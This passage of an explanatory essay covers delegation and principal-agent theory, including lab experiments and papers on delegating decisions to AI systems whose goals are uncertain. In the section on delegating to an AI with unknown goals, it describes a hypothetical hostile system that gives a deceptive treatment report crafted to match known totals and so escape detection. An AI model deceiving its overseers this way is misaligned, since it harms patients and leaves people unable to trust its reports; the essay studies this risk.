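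The value of a cap depends on how well the board can enforce it. If the extreme adviser in the last example gets around the 16.3 million cap more than about one time in five, perhaps by splitting one project into several, the board does better to ask for a report and set the budget itself.

The principal must also keep to the arrangement, although it will often regret individual decisions. *Relational delegation* (2007) studies principals whose power to commit is limited. When the agent's bias is small, letting it choose anything below a threshold is still best for any smooth distribution of states. Outsourcing the decision can be best only if the principal's power to commit is weak enough.

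The comparison also depends on squared losses, under which a small constant bias adds very little loss. Suppose instead that the warehouse project survives if the budget is within 2 million of the right figure and collapses otherwise, and that the adviser wants 2.4 million more than the right figure. If the adviser has full control, the budget is always 2.4 million too high and every project collapses. If the board sets 10 million itself, 20% survive. If the board asks, the adviser can say whether the right figure is above or below 5.2 million. The board then sets 12.6 million if it is above and 2.6 million if it is below, and 40% survive. Letting the adviser choose under the usual cap saves no more projects than the board does by deciding alone. To match the result of asking, the board would have to permit only selected budgets, such as 2.6 and 12.6 million.

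For a yes-or-no decision, delegating may be no better than asking for a recommendation, because a recommendation that the principal always follows has the same result as letting the agent decide. If the principal also has private information, asking can be better, because the principal can combine the agent's report with what it already knows.

### What managers do

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, tested this choice in a laboratory. A manager and a worker had three possible projects, and only the worker knew which of four states had occurred. The manager could ask the worker for a message or delegate the decision, and could ban some projects when delegating. In three of the states, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the worker wanted project C, which paid the manager 10 points, while project A paid the manager 120.

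If the manager bans C, she loses 90 points in the state where C is best for both. She gains 70 in the conflict state, because the worker then settles for B. The ban therefore raises her expected score if the conflict state is more than 30% likely. Managers who delegated did set tighter limits as conflict became more likely, as the theory predicts. But their choice between asking and delegating showed no significant trend as interests became more aligned, and many kept the decision for themselves.

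Their reluctance did less harm than expected in theory. Workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted their messages mainly when interests conflicted, so messages carried more information than in the simplest equilibria. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof think a modest share of trusting managers may sustain this, since their trust gives even a calculating worker a reason to keep messages informative.

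People also distinguish between asking an AI system for advice and letting it act. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 participants chose among three AI advisers for everyday moral dilemmas. The adviser they most often chose to consult (40% of choices) reasoned from the participant's own values but recommended the opposite decision. For new tasks, preferences shifted toward advisers that also agreed with participants' decisions. The share who wanted no adviser was 12% for consultation and 38% for letting the system act on their behalf. Being more reluctant to delegate is sensible for people who are unsure of a system's goals, since those who keep the decision can benefit from a contrary opinion and still reject it. However, the tasks were hypothetical, and a wrong choice had no consequences for the participants.

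### Delegating to an AI system with unknown goals

The mixture of nearly loyal and extreme advisers resembles a model in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025). In the model, a designer uses an AI system to help decide which patients to treat. The system's goals are either the same as the designer's or the opposite, and the designer doesn't know which. The designer's payoff is 1 for treating a patient who needs it, -1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating.

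Suppose 40% of patients need treatment, and the designer gives the system a characteristic that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%. At best, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the system reports this, and the designer earns 0.4 per patient. At worst, a hostile system reports that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This matches the known total of 40%, so the designer can't detect the lie by checking the report against past data. The designer then treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient.

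The designer can limit the harm by limiting how many patients the system can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the system sees only a characteristic that separates 1% of them from the rest, a hostile system can cause at most that 1% to get the wrong treatment, and a loyal one can help no more than that. A budget cap instead limits how far each decision can go wrong.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) allow for uncertainty about an agent's beliefs as well as its values. They add a third factor, reach, meaning the decisions and options available to the agent. Their strictest standard is universal delegation, under which the principal expects to do at least as well by delegating as by keeping the decision, whatever decision has to be made.

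If the principal and agent share the same values, universal delegation requires what Herrmann and colleagues call total trust, which means that if the principal learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, the principal must expect so too. If their values can differ, the requirement is stronger. The agent must strictly prefer every option that the principal would strictly prefer after learning the agent's beliefs and values.

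The standard is so demanding because the proof turns any disagreement between the principal and the agent into a decision that the principal loses by delegating. The decision offers only the two options they disagree about and matters only in the circumstances where they disagree. For example, the warehouse adviser with a bias of $3 million fails when the right budget is $10 million and the only choices are $10 million and $15 million, because $15 million is closer to the $13 million it wants. An adviser with a bias of $1 fails in the same way if the choices are $10,000,000 and $10,000,001.50.

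The theorem therefore rules out even tiny differences in values, but it does not show that they cause large losses. The one-dollar adviser would cost the board almost nothing over a lifetime of ordinary budgets. The result also assumes that both parties maximize expected utility, that the agent is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that any two options can be spliced into a new one. In practice, a principal delegates a particular kind of decision, and limits on the agent's actions remove many of the troublesome choices.

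For such cases, Herrmann and colleagues compare how well the principal and the agent would do on the decisions each is likely to face. In one example, a box contains −5, 3 or 8, all equally likely, and Alice can open it or leave it. Opening it earns her 2 on average. Bob can first look into a different box, which rules out one of the three amounts, but he values opening at either 4 more or 3 less than Alice does. If he decides, she earns 1.92 on average, so she should decide herself. If Bob could see inside Alice's box, she would earn at least 3.17 on average by letting him decide, even though their values would differ as much as before, because he would make few mistakes.

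The range of options open to an agent can matter as much as the agent's accuracy. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, but Alice draws one of three boxes at random and Bob draws one of five. Bob's two extra boxes are good, so the average payoff rises from 0.67 to 1.90 if he decides. Alice would still gain by delegating if Bob kept 1 of that payoff for himself.

The scoring rule that Herrmann and colleagues propose can mislead a principal because it counts a missed gain twice, once as a loss and once as an absent gain. In a third example, Alice would leave a box closed and earn nothing on her own, and a cautious expert charges $50 to decide for her. Under the rule, she should hire the expert, but after the fee she would lose about $27 on average. A principal is safer comparing expected payoffs directly.

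### Misjudging how closely an AI system agrees

All these calculations start from the principal's beliefs about the agent, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 people make nine economic choices and then paid them to predict accurately what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In one task, a person could give away some of 100 tokens, and the recipient would get two for each one given. People gave 29 on average and predicted that the model would give 33, but it gave 64.

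He and colleagues measure accuracy on a scale where 0 means that the average prediction matches what people choose and 1 means that it matches what the model chooses. The nine scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Participants' predictions also varied with their own choices. In the same task, if one participant gave 10 tokens more than another, they predicted that the model would give about 5 more. He and colleagues found no evidence that people with more experience of AI made better predictions.

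In their model, such mistakes lead people to delegate too much, and a better AI system can leave them worse off. Suppose a user who acts without studying a problem has an expected squared loss of 1, and the system's choices are off by 2.1. The user believes the error is half as large, so they expect a loss of 1.05² = 1.10 from delegating and decide against it. If an improved system is off by only 1.9, the user expects a loss of 0.95² = 0.90. A user for whom studying the problem would take a lot of effort then delegates, and the actual loss is 1.9² = 3.61.

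The experiment measured predictions and did not let anyone delegate, so the excess delegation is derived from the model, not observed. Participants in the other two studies were often reluctant to give up control, which may offset some of the misjudgment. GPT-4o is also an old model, and it knew nothing about the individual user's tastes. Users could narrow the gap by stating their tastes. He and colleagues expect newer systems to come closer to what people predict on average, but think people will keep projecting their own preferences onto whatever system they use.

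Experience corrects such beliefs only if people notice the errors. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes users who move between five ways of working with an AI system, from rebuilding every argument themselves to accepting its output with little scrutiny. They switch according to how much they trust the system, which errors they detect and how much effort checking takes. Users who mainly want output can end up accepting everything. They find few errors because they rarely look, so their trust stays high.

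Hila argues that this can become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by checking less but everyone is worse off when all do so. Suppose each of ten colleagues saves 5 hours by not checking an AI-written report, but the errors in each unchecked report make every colleague, including its author, lose 1 hour. Each person gains 4 hours by skipping the check, whatever the others do. If all ten skip it, each saves 5 hours but loses 10, a net loss of 5 hours. Hila proposes shared standards that commit everyone to checking.

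The model is conceptual, with no data on how many users follow this path. An employer could find out by planting errors in AI-written reports and recording whether staff catch fewer of them as their trust grows.
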